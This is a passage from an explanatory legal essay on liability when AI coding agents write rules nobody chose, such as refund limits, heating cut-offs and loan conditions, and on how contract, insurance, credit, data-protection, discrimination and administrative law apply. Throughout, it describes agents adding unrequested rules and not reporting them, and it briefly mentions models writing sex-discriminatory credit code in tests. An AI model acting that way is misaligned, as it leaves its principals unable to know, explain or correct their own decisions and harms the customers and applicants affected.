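| Product liability under the directive | An unsafe product that caused listed damage | Nothing |

The contract row is based on booking terms that promised a full refund. If the terms set out the sliding scale instead, the same code might cost the company nothing.

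Even in the worst case, the invented rule costs the company less than €240,000. The company already had that money, and paying it out gives customers what they should have received. Its losses are the extra costs, such as staff time, interest and legal fees, and the lost bookings from people who no longer trust it.

### If the company bought the software

The customers' best claim does not change if an outside supplier used the coding agent. Their contract is still with the cottage company, and blaming the supplier's software is no defence to a claim for breach of contract. Suing the supplier would gain them little. They have no contract with it, a negligence claim would probably fail because the loss is purely financial, and the directive does not cover the loss.

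The company can then claim against the supplier under their contract. It would need to show that the software breached a warranty, or that the supplier had not used the skill and care it promised. But it could not simply recover the €240,000, because it would have refunded the same amount earlier if the page had worked as the booking terms required. Its claim is for the extra costs the defect caused, which might be a small fraction of that sum.

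The position reverses if the invented rule is too generous. Suppose the company's usual terms refund half, but the supplier's page gives the same 1,200 customers a full refund. The company has paid out €240,000 it never meant to pay, and customers who relied on the page would have good arguments for keeping the money. This time the whole amount is the company's loss. If the supplier charges €30,000 a year and the contract caps its liability at one year's fees, the company can recover at most €30,000 and bears at least €210,000.

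A business that buys software is therefore most at risk from invented rules that favour its customers, which are also the rules customers are least likely to complain about.

### Tracing the loss to the tool provider

Whoever bears the loss may try to recover it from the company that supplied the coding agent. Whether this works will probably depend on the provider's terms. Treude (2026) compared 14 policy documents from nine providers, as they stood in February 2026, in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*. Two researchers read the documents independently and sorted the clauses by how they treated ownership, liability, data and delegated use.

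The documents consistently gave users both rights in the output and responsibility for it. OpenAI's terms, for example, assign the output to the user but require the user to check that it is accurate and appropriate, with human review where that makes sense. GitHub's terms make users responsible for ensuring that Copilot's suggestions do not break the law. If the half refund breaches consumer law, a clause like GitHub's leaves the company that used the tool responsible.

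Some terms go further and require the user to indemnify the provider, which means covering the provider's losses. Replit's indemnity covers any loss it suffers because of the user's use of its platform. Cursor's covers claims arising from unauthorised use, breaches of the law or content the user submitted. If a cottage customer sued one of these providers, the provider might therefore try to recover its losses from the cottage company.

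Anthropic's consumer terms cap its total liability at $100 or what the user paid, whichever is greater. That cap applies to individual subscribers, and a commercial agreement can set a different one, so a business needs to know which terms its developers work under. A developer who uses a personal subscription for a work project may leave the employer with very little to claim.

Terms for organisations can offer more protection. Treude found that OpenAI protects enterprise customers against some claims over output, but not if they disabled or ignored relevant citation, filtering or safety features. The references to citation and filtering suggest that this protection is mainly for claims about copied material, so it would probably not help with a refund limit that copies nobody's work.

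Under the directive, a contract cannot exclude or reduce what a manufacturer owes an injured person, so a $100 cap on liability would not bind the family in the cold cottage. The cap would still bind the cottage company, whose own losses the directive does not cover.

The family's claim against the tool provider is much less certain to succeed. The directive's preamble treats AI providers as manufacturers, which makes the coding agent a product. But the agent supplied source code, and the unsafe product was the heating system that ran it. The family might argue that the code became a defective component of that system, since the maker of a defective component can also be liable. The provider could then argue in defence that the component was defective because of the heating system's design or its manufacturer's instructions. A court would have to decide whether "turn off the heating in empty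 cottages" is an instruction that caused the defect, or a request that left the dangerous details to the agent.

Treude argues that making the user responsible was coherent when a person supervised each suggestion, but fits less well now that agents carry out long tasks alone. Providers can reasonably reply that they cannot know a customer's refund policy, whereas the customer can read the code. That reply is persuasive about what a rule says, but less persuasive about whether the agent reports the rule, because the provider designs the agent. In tests by Ji and colleagues, questions came up about three times as often in one product as in another running the same model. It would be fairer to leave the deploying organisation responsible for its refund policy and make the provider answer for an agent that does not report its choices. The terms in Treude's study do not make this distinction,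 because they treat whatever the agent does as the user's own use of the tool.

### What insurers ask and exclude

Insurance could cover some of the loss, depending on how the company uses AI. Charpentier (2026), in *Vibe Coding and the Next Silent Cyber Risk*, proposes questions for insurers to put to businesses that build software by telling an AI what they want. Several would apply directly to the refund page:

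- Can coding agents change pricing systems or payment flows?
- Does the business keep the prompts, the tool versions, the code changes and the approvals?
- Does a qualified person review high-risk functions, rather than the person who prompted the tool?
- Could the business reconstruct the path from prompt to release after a loss?

Charpentier would ask less of low-risk prototypes and more of code that handles prices, payments or decisions about customers. The questions are sensible, but they could miss an invented rule, because a qualified reviewer might be a senior engineer, who would approve the half refund for the same reasons as any other programmer. To catch such rules, an insurer would also have to ask whether the person with authority over refunds had seen the terms.

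These are one actuarial writer's proposals, though the market seems to be moving in the same direction. United Policyholders' *Policyholders should negotiate to limit AI exclusions at renewal* warns businesses to expect increasingly detailed questions when they apply for cover.

Insurers have also begun to exclude AI risks. AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley asked US regulators to let them offer policies that exclude liabilities tied to AI tools, according to a November 2025 report in the Financial Times that beSpacific's *Insurance carriers quietly back away from covering AI outputs* cites. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard US policy wording, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* explains that it removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising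 from generative AI. (The "silent AI" of the title is cover under policies that never mention AI.)

This exclusion hardly affects the half refund, which causes none of those harms, but it could matter a great deal for the heating rule. A business that sells software in Europe and has this exclusion in its insurance policy could lose cover for injuries caused by AI-written code just as the directive makes it easier for injured people to claim compensation.

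A claim that software is defective may instead fall under technology errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in technology products and services. A software supplier is more likely to have this cover than a firm that rents out cottages. Fenwick reports that some insurers now refuse to cover AI output under these policies, while others add cover for specified AI risks. Some policies that protect directors and managers contain "absolute" exclusions for any claim arising from the use of AI.

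Which insurance policy applies usually depends on what the claimant alleges, so a customer who alleges a faulty website may trigger different cover from one who alleges discrimination. Even a policy that covers software errors might not cover the €240,000, because an insurer could argue that a company suffers no insurable loss when it returns money it owed to customers.

The wording of an exclusion can matter as much as the type of policy. United Policyholders warns about exclusions for claims "in any way connected to" AI, which an insurer might use to reject a claim about professional services because the business had used AI in its marketing. The cancellation page contains no AI, but a coding agent wrote it, and an insurer could call that a connection even years later.

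## Decisions that an organisation must be able to explain

A claim in contract or product liability starts from a loss. Other laws regulate how an organisation makes decisions, and an organisation can break them even if its rule is reasonable. Some require it to give people the true reason for a refusal. Others require it to describe its decision-making, or assess the risks, before the first decision. An organisation that doesn't know its own rule will find it hard to meet either kind of requirement.

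Most of these laws cover only decisions with serious consequences, so they rarely apply to something like a half refund on a holiday. A loan refusal is a better example. Suppose an online lender asks a coding agent to "approve or decline loan applications automatically, using our affordability check". The agent's code runs the check, but it also declines anyone who has lived at their current address for less than 12 months, a condition nobody at the lender chose. A nurse who moved eight months ago for a better-paid job passes the affordability check, but the code declines the loan. The refusal letter uses an older template, which gives the reason as insufficient income.

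The 12-month rule itself is defensible, since someone who has just moved can be harder to trace if they stop paying, and a manager might have chosen the same limit. The problem is that the letter is false, so the organisation cannot defend it.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 entitles rejected applicants to know why a lender turned them down. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally gives the lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Citing its internal standards or policies is not specific enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and that the lender must disclose any single factor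 that triggers an automatic refusal.

The 12-month rule is such a factor, and the lender could easily have disclosed it. "Length of residence" is one of the reasons on the regulation's sample form. The commentary uses it as an example of a sufficient description, since the lender need not explain how long a residence would have been enough. The nurse's letter would have been accurate if it had given this reason instead of the one about income.

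Strictly speaking, Regulation B requires an accurate letter but does not require any manager to know the rule. If the agent had also updated the letter template, every applicant would have received the right reason, even if nobody in charge knew the rule. But the ticket mentioned only the decision, and a different part of the system produced the letters. The letters were therefore wrong, and no one could notice the error without knowing the rule.

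The lender might argue that the faulty notice was an inadvertent error, which Regulation B excuses. The excuse covers mechanical, electronic and clerical errors that were unintentional and happened despite procedures reasonably designed to prevent them. The commentary gives a computer malfunction as one example, but the lender's software did not malfunction. A lender that released the code without checking why it rejected applicants would also struggle to show that it had such procedures.

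Federal guidance used to reject a similar excuse. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, said in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders had to give reasons even when a complex algorithm made the decision, and that failing to understand their own methods was no defence. In a second circular, released in September 2023, the CFPB said lenders could not tick a reason on the sample form unless it accurately described why they had refused credit.

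The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*, and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) (2025) counts 67 documents withdrawn that day. The withdrawal removed the agency's interpretation but left the statute and the regulation's wording on reasons in place. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) suggests that lenders document how their policies fit the law itself, and notes that state enforcement and private lawsuits continue.

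The circulars mattered most for models that even their developers cannot fully explain. Any programmer who opens the file can read the lender's 12-month condition, so a court would hardly need guidance to reject the argument that the condition was too complicated to report.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

If the lender operated in Germany, it would face broader duties under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Article 22 does not mention AI, so even a decision made by comparing two dates can count as automated.

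The ban does not apply when the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when legislation authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, put their side and contest the decision. The nurse could do all this without success if the employee handling the complaint believed that the problem was income.

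The Court of Justice of the European Union extended Article 22 in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay. A bank refused somebody a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the decision was the bank's. The court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could have avoided Article 22 because it did not refuse the loan, and the bank might not have known how the score was calculated.

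An invented rule in a scoring company's software could therefore make that company answerable for the decision, even if a lender sends the refusal. This reasoning is much harder to extend to the coding agent's provider, which scored no applicants and never handled the nurse's data.

Applicants also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court interpreted this right in its Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment of February 2025, in a case where a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. It held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company objects that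 this would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's.

Such an explanation would take one sentence for the nurse: the code would have approved the loan if the nurse had lived at the same address for four more months. Few automated decisions are so easy to explain. The only reason the lender can't explain this one is that nobody there knows about the condition.

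The GDPR also sets duties that apply before anyone complains. The lender must tell applicants about the logic of automated decisions when it collects their data. If it systematically and extensively evaluates people by automated means and bases significant decisions on the results, it must carry out an impact assessment before it starts. If the agent adds the 12-month condition after the lender has finished the notice to applicants and the impact assessment, both become inaccurate when the code goes live. Breaches can lead to fines, and individuals can claim compensation for losses they prove, including purely financial losses, which the EU's product liability directive does not cover.

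These provisions may change, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to reword Article 22 as part of a package of amendments to digital laws. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July 2026 that the package was still in the legislative process and that disagreement among member states had delayed a vote.

### California's rules and their exemptions

From 1 January 2027, businesses in California must comply with new rules on automated decision-making technology under the state's privacy act. According to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* (2025), the rules define this as technology that runs computations on personal information to replace a human decision-maker, entirely or in large part. The definition does not require machine learning. An article in the National Law Review notes that it can cover basic rule-based tools, and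 even a spreadsheet that replaces a human decision.

The rules don't apply to a business if a person is genuinely involved in each decision. Under the test that Faegre Drinker quotes, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. If the lender had a clerk who confirmed each refusal but saw only the word "declined", the clerk would probably fail this test, because there would be nothing on the screen to analyse. Even a conscientious clerk might assume that the affordability check had produced the result.

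Where the rules apply, a business must give people a notice before it uses the technology on them. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists what the notice must contain, including the categories of personal information that affect the output. Afterwards, people can ask how the technology processed their information to reach the result. The business must generally also offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

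Businesses must also assess the risks before they start using such technology for significant decisions. Morgan Lewis' *CPPA Board Finalizes New Rules on ADMT, Cybersecurity Audits, and Risk Assessments* (2025) stresses that they must keep the assessments up to date. The assessment must describe the technology's logic, including its assumptions. This is one of the few duties that might reveal an invented rule before it affects anyone, provided that whoever writes the assessment reads the code rather than just repeating the ticket.

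The rules cover lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. But they may exclude much of what this lender does, because California's privacy act exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers. They also apply only to businesses that have annual revenue above about $28 million or that handle or sell a lot of personal data. They would apply more clearly to a large holiday company whose agent-written page rejects job applicants with a gap in employment.

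### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on AI in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments but retains duties to inform people and keep records. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay the start, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan still gave the date as 1 January.

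The new act's scope no longer depends on whether a system uses AI. It covers technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce output that helps to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about a person. The output must also materially influence a decision in a listed field, such as lending, insurance, employment or public benefits. To do so, it must be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome. The lender's code meets both conditions because its output alone determines the decision.

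The act exempts calculators, databases and spreadsheets that need human analysis, but the loan page is none of these. It also exempts activities relating to fraud prevention technology, so the lender might argue afterwards that the 12-month rule was an identity check. If a manager had chosen the rule, minutes or emails could show whether that was its purpose. But if the agent invented it, nobody at the lender had a purpose in mind, and a comment the agent left in the code would be weak evidence of one.

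After a refusal, the lender has 30 days to describe the decision in plain language and explain the technology's role in it. The applicant can ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must not simply defer to the software, and must have enough information to understand the main factors behind its output. A lender that doesn't know about the 12-month rule cannot give its reviewers that information. Even if a reviewer overturned the nurse's refusal, the rule would remain, and the software would decline the next person who had just moved.

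The state's draft regulations go further. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August, would require specific principal reasons and the disclosure of any factor that led to an automatic denial. One example is an income limit of $75,000 for a grant to home buyers, the kind of condition an agent might write. An organisation that could not accurately explain the principal reasons for the technology's influence would not comply. Not knowing the rule would therefore be a breach in itself, which it is not under Regulation B.

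A lender that sends a proper federal credit notice would not need to send a separate Colorado notice if the federal one includes the additional information Colorado requires. The nurse's false letter would not qualify for this exception.

Colorado revised the draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for that hearing, sets out the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. The Chamber asked Colorado, among other things, to exclude tools that apply "deterministic, pre-set human criteria", such as if-then cut-offs, arguing that they exercise no discretion of their own.

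This is a fair point about a cut-off that a credit committee adopted and a programmer copied into code, because the computer adds nothing and the committee can explain its reasons. But the 12-month limit is deterministic and is not a human criterion. If Colorado adopted the Chamber's wording, lenders would have to know who set each cut-off before they could tell whether the act applied.

The department's draft would presume material influence in certain circumstances. Its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed letting organisations rebut this presumption with cut-offs that they had documented beforehand and applied consistently. The 12-month rule would not qualify because nobody documented it, even though the code applies it consistently.

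Enforcement will be limited. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that only the attorney general can enforce the act, that individuals cannot sue under it, and that it exempts many industries. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give an organisation 60 days to correct a violation, if it can be corrected, before taking action. A lender that discovered its 12-month rule through such a notice could probably fix the code and the letters in that time.

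### Is AI-written code an AI system?

Unlike these laws, the EU's AI Act applies only to software that counts as AI. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which makes them subject to requirements on risk management, documentation and human oversight. Some organisations must also assess how such a system could affect fundamental rights before they use it for lending decisions.

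The coding agent is an AI system, but its provider did not design it to assess creditworthiness. The loan page assesses borrowers using fixed conditions. The high-risk duties therefore apply to the page only if ordinary code becomes an AI system when an AI writes its rules.

Article 3 defines an AI system as one that, among other things, infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12, part of the preamble, says the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". Read literally, this exclusion does not cover the loan page, because no natural person defined the 12-month limit.

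The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition give this reading some support. Under them, inference can happen while developers build a system as well as when it runs, which is necessary to cover ordinary machine learning. A decision tree trained on past loans may end up as a fixed list of conditions, including one about length of residence, but it is still the product of AI techniques. The loan page could contain an identical condition, and it would seem strange to count only one of them as AI when a machine produced both. The guidelines also describe the basic data processing they exclude as following rules that humans programmed.

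The arguments that the loan page is not an AI system are stronger. Falling outside an exclusion does not mean that a system meets the definition, and Article 3 still requires the system itself to infer. The loan page only compares two dates. The inference took place in a separate system, the coding agent, which had finished its work before the nurse applied. A trained decision tree is different because its developers produced its method of scoring people by learning from data. Recitals also only help to interpret a law and cannot extend it.

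The literal reading would also turn a large share of new business software into AI systems, including payroll programs and ticket machines, because one AI-written rule would be enough. Only those with listed uses would be high-risk, but legislators who wanted to separate AI from traditional software probably did not intend such a broad definition.

The word "defined" is also open to interpretation. If a credit manager reads the 12-month limit and adopts it, a natural person has arguably defined it, no matter who or what wrote it first. A developer who approved the code without noticing the limit has a much weaker claim to have defined it. On that view, whether the software is legally AI could depend on the rule owner's sign-off, which would be awkward for a definition of technology.

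The loan page is probably not an AI system. This is an inference from the text, since the guidelines do not deal with fixed code that an AI wrote, and they do not bind the courts anyway. The answer would be different if the agent had trained a scoring model on the lender's past loans. A ticket that asks only for automatic decisions also lets the agent choose between fixed code and a trained model, so the agent could bring the lender within the Act without anyone there having decided to use AI for lending.

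The lender has time to find out. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed many of the high-risk duties that had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* (2026), the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those used for credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products.

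### Which laws reach ordinary code

Most of these laws apply to the 12-month rule because they cover a type of decision or automation in general. The table describes the case where the code refuses loans without any real human involvement.

| Law | What triggers it | Does it reach the 12-month rule? |
|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A refusal of credit, by any method | Yes |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision made solely by automated means | Yes |
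| California's rules | Computation that replaces a human decision in a listed field | In principle, though much lending data is exempt |
| Colorado's act, from 1 January 2027 | Computation that materially influences a decision in a listed field | Probably |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 | An AI system with a listed use | Probably not, if the code is fixed |

For invented rules, automation is a better trigger for the duty to explain than AI is. The nurse needs an explanation just as much whether the condition came from a programmer, a coding agent or a trained model. An organisation may also not know which of them wrote a given line of code, particularly in software it bought, and a law triggered by AI would require it to find out first.

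The drawback is that laws like Colorado's also cover rules as simple as an income limit that a charity has applied openly for 20 years, and Crenshaw's complaint about compliance costs has some force in that case. Limiting the law to decisions about loans, jobs and similar matters reduces the burden. A lighter duty for rules that the organisation has already published would also reduce it, and would give the organisation a reason to find out what its rules are.

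### Discrimination that nobody intended

Discrimination law applies to the lender's rules no matter how the lender made them. US law distinguishes two kinds of claim. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026) describes disparate impact as involving practices that are neutral on their face but adversely affect people in a protected group.

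Suppose first that the agent's code deducts points from women's applications. In tests, models have written such functions, including for credit decisions. The code explicitly treats women differently, but no one at the lender intended this or knew about it. In the litigation over Workday's hiring software, the company's lawyer conceded that an employer must know about such a criterion before it can be liable for intentional discrimination.

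The lender should not rely on that. The commentary to Regulation B has long stated that disparate treatment is illegal whether or not it results from a conscious intent to discriminate. In a 1991 case about a battery maker that barred fertile women from certain jobs, the US Supreme Court held that good intentions do not make an openly sex-based policy neutral. That employer knew its own policy, however, so the case does not settle what happens when nobody has read the rule. A court could reasonably treat the code as the lender's policy without inquiring further. It would be hard to justify giving women a weaker claim because the lender had not checked its software.

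The 12-month rule, by contrast, never mentions a protected characteristic, but it may still disadvantage some groups more than others. If it rejected 30% of applicants from one ethnic group and 10% of everyone else, a disparate impact claim would usually proceed in stages. The applicants would show that the rule caused the difference. The lender would then have to show that the rule served a legitimate business need, and the applicants could reply that a less harmful rule would have met that need equally well.

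Disparate impact does not require intent, so it fits invented rules much better than disparate treatment does. The second stage would be difficult for the lender. It could look afterwards for evidence that people who have recently moved repay less often, and might find some. But it would have no record of anyone considering that question, and many of the applicants the rule rejected would have passed the affordability check, the only test the lender asked for.

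In US credit law, this route has recently narrowed. The CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026), the agency reasoned that the statute forbids discrimination "on the basis of" a characteristic, and that this phrase does not refer to an action's effects. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that the agency had not taken this position in nearly 50 years, and that most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received were opposed.

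Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree. Judges interpret statutes for themselves, and the CFPB's rule did not change the statute. The act does protect lenders that follow an official regulation in good faith, even if a court later finds the regulation invalid. But a lender that did not know it had a 12-month rule may struggle to show that it adopted that rule in reliance on a regulation.

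The change is also limited to credit. Congress wrote disparate impact claims into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court accepted them in 2015 under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgage lending. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but private claimants can still bring them. The rule that rejected cleaners with a gap in employment therefore remains more exposed to a disparate impact claim than the rule that rejected the nurse.

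The EU concept of indirect discrimination is similar and does not depend on intention either. It covers sex and ethnic origin in access to services generally. A neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Here too, the lender would have to supply an aim for a rule it had adopted without one.

In Colorado discrimination cases, the state's act requires courts to divide fault between deployers and developers according to their share in the violation, and using automated technology is no defence. The act also voids contract terms that would make one of them cover liability for the other's discriminatory acts. These rules would help the lender against a company that sold it a finished loan system. They would probably not help against the coding agent's provider, which counts as a developer only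 if it made a product or component meant for such decisions. A lender that had an agent build the page in-house may be the only party at fault under the act.

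## Public bodies and rules that need lawful procedure

If the cottage company's head of sales accepts an invented refund rule, it becomes the company's rule. A public official often can't adopt a rule so easily. An agency has only the powers that legislation gives it, and it may have to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before the rule can bind anyone. A rule that first appears in code hasn't been through those steps, so it may be invalid even if it is sensible.

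Suppose a state's regulations offer low-income households a winter grant for "reasonable" heating costs. The agency in charge asks a coding agent to "calculate each household's grant", and the agent writes code that caps the grant at $150 a month. A family that spends $210 on heating in January receives $150. The cap doesn't become law just because the agency's director likes it.

### Notice and comment

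The federal Administrative Procedure Act (APA) sets out the usual US procedure, called notice and comment. An agency publishes its proposal, invites comments, and issues a final rule that responds to them and gives reasons. The APA exempts rules on public benefits, but Congress and federal agencies have overridden that exemption for food stamps and for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. State procedure acts govern how states run these programmes, and they generally require some public participation too.

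Public comment partly stands in for individual hearings. The US Supreme Court reasoned in 1915 that when a rule affects many people, they cannot all have a direct say in it. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, argues that automated systems can leave people with neither a hearing nor a chance to comment. These systems decide individual cases, which call for hearings, and may change the rules in the process, which calls for public comment.

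One could reply that an accident of programming is not a rule. The APA defines a rule as an agency statement "designed to implement, interpret, or prescribe law or policy", and nobody at the agency designed the $150 cap. Citron answers that courts look at what an agency does. In a 1994 case, a federal appeals court found that an agency had adopted a binding rule because it had followed a supposedly non-binding policy statement in about 292 of 300 cases. That case differs from the $150 cap, however, because the agency had written its policy down.

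The family may not need to win this argument. If the cap is a binding rule, the agency adopted it without the required procedure. If it isn't a rule, it has no legal force, and the agency still owes the family its reasonable costs. The agency's best argument is that the cap only interprets the word "reasonable", which would not need notice and comment.

### Colorado's 900 incorrect rules

Citron's main example is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which decided who qualified for Medicaid, food stamps and other support. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. Citron found many of them in the state's notes on later corrections.

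| What the code did | What the law provided |
|---|---|
| Applied income and asset limits to Medicaid patients with breast or cervical cancer | Neither federal nor state law authorised these limits |
| Refused Medicaid to pregnant women who were "not in an approved facility" | Federal law did not allow this ground for refusal |
| Stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems | State law barred this unless a court had found misuse of food stamps |
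| Gave food stamps to college students who worked under 20 hours a week | Federal law required 20 hours |

The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions in this period. Newspapers reported the cancer rule in 2005, but the state took about two years to correct it. Caseworkers entered false data to get round the errors, and officials published 5,943 pages of such workarounds. In 2008 Colorado repaid the US Department of Agriculture $9.4 million for errors in processing food stamps, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026).

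Caseworkers reviewed and finalised the computer's decisions, but the errors got through. Citron attributes this partly to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it. Having public employees write much of the policy logic did not prevent the errors either. An outside contractor built the system, but the agency's staff built the tables that contained the rules.

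Most of these were miscodings, but one seems to have filled a gap in policy. The system made caseworkers record whether a homeless applicant was a "beggar", a question that no federal or state policy called for. Citron requested the programmers' notes to learn whether the programmers or the officials had come up with the question, but received only the corrections to the tables.

Citron also imagines a 60-year-old woman who has lost her apartment, spent two weeks at her sister's and now lives on the street. Federal law counts people as homeless during a temporary stay of up to 90 days with someone else, which can increase their food stamps. If the system does not count her as homeless, she cannot tell why. The caseworker may have misunderstood the facts, or the code may wrongly exclude anyone who has stayed with relatives. A hearing about her two weeks at her sister's would correct only the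 caseworker's mistake.

### Citron's remedies

An expert could find the fault in the code, but courts might not order the agency to pay for that expert. When claimants ask for an extra safeguard, courts weigh the claimant's interest, the likely gain in accuracy and the cost to the government. Citron objects that this test counts the expert's whole fee against a single case, even though the corrected code would help all later applicants. The fee has probably fallen since 2008, because a coding agent can explain a condition in minutes, but the claimant still has to get the code.

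Citron would therefore have agencies publish their source code. But no US government agency makes its eligibility code open source, according to *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, the Digital Government Hub's summary of research that finished in February 2025. Citron also proposes review boards that would let the public comment on a system's design, and would require hearing officers to explain how much they relied on the computer.

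The most practical remedy is for independent policy experts to write hypothetical cases with the correct results, which the agency would run before launch and after every policy change. An agent's own tests can miss an invented rule because they are written as if the rule were correct. A case with a $210 heating bill would expose the cap, provided that one of the experts thought to include a bill that large.

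Some tests do not need a known answer. Gogani-Khiabani, Dewangan and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models*, describe checks that compare two similar taxpayers. One can be written like this:

*∀x, y: (x ≡ y except for blindness ∧ Blind(x) ∧ ¬Blind(y)) ⇒ F(x) ≥ F(y)*

*F* is the taxpayer's result, where higher is better. A blind taxpayer must do at least as well as an otherwise identical sighted one. For the heating grant, a similar test could raise a family's bill from $150 to $160 and check that the grant rises too. The capped code would fail, and an official would then have to decide whether $160 is still reasonable.

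### The Arkansas home-care cases

In Arkansas, officials knew about the rule and wanted it, but there was a dispute about how they had told the public. The state's Medicaid programme pays for attendants who help disabled people with tasks such as dressing and bathing. Nurses had set each person's weekly hours by judgement for about 17 years, according to a case summary by Midpage. In January 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services began using an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs), which sorts people into tiers with fixed hours.

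Bradley Ledgerwood and six others sued in January 2017. They alleged that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. Midpage's summary describes people going without food, lying in soiled clothing and missing treatment. The trial court temporarily stopped the department from reassessing the seven, and the state Supreme Court upheld that order in November 2017.

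The final ruling, on 14 May 2018, was about procedure. The notice the department published in 2015 did not explain the nature and significance of the new method. The judge barred the department from using RUGs for anyone in the state until it had properly adopted a rule. He did not hold that an algorithm may never set care hours, or that these hours were too low.

Within days the department adopted the same method through an emergency rule. The Arkansas Code (2016) allows emergency rules without notice, for up to 120 days, if the agency gives written reasons for finding an imminent peril to public health, safety or welfare. The judge called the emergency "fabricated and manufactured", suspended the rule and held the department in contempt. In April 2019 the Arkansas Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding (*Ark. Dep't of Human Servs. v. Ledgerwood*, 2019). The earlier order had barred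 RUGs only until the department properly adopted a rule, and the majority held that the emergency procedure met that condition. The dissent noted that the official who signed the justification had testified that she knew of no facts establishing a peril.

By then the department had taken public comments, held five hearings and adopted a permanent rule, so the judge lifted the ban on 8 October 2018, the *Arkansas Democrat-Gazette* reported. The algorithm that had cut people's hours was lawful again. In January 2019 the department replaced it with a different method, under which some people lost their places in the programme.

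Notice and comment therefore gives people a chance to object but does not entitle them to a better rule. It can also miss errors in the code. The Markup (2020) reported that the vendor's software had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, and that this error reduced the hours of hundreds of people. Their advocates discovered it only during litigation. A fuller notice about RUGs would not have revealed the error, because the notice would have described the method and the error was in the software.

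An agency with an invented rule is in a worse position than Arkansas was. The Arkansas department could have described RUGs in its notice, but the heating agency couldn't have described its cap because it didn't know the cap existed.

### Choices in a faithful translation

People who try to translate law into code find that copying it is not enough. Supporters of "rules as code" want governments to publish an official translation of their rules that computers can apply directly.

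Merigoux and colleagues examined French housing benefits in 2023 using Catala, a programming language for legislation. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) describes how legal analysis and interviews revealed interpretive "micro-choices", small decisions that the coding requires. In an invented example, a formula might divide the rent among the occupants and subtract a fixed amount without specifying whether to round before or after subtracting. Either order would be faithful to the text, but a family near a threshold might qualify under only one.

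Bae's survey includes larger differences. Legally trained people who encoded the Australian Copyright Act produced different versions unless they first agreed on key terms. Under competing readings of Italy's electoral law, the 2022 votes elect different deputies. So even a coding agent that follows the law as carefully as possible will make choices that somebody else could reasonably have made differently. Finding out what the agent chose is therefore more important, even though the case for blaming it is weaker.

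### AI models and benefits law

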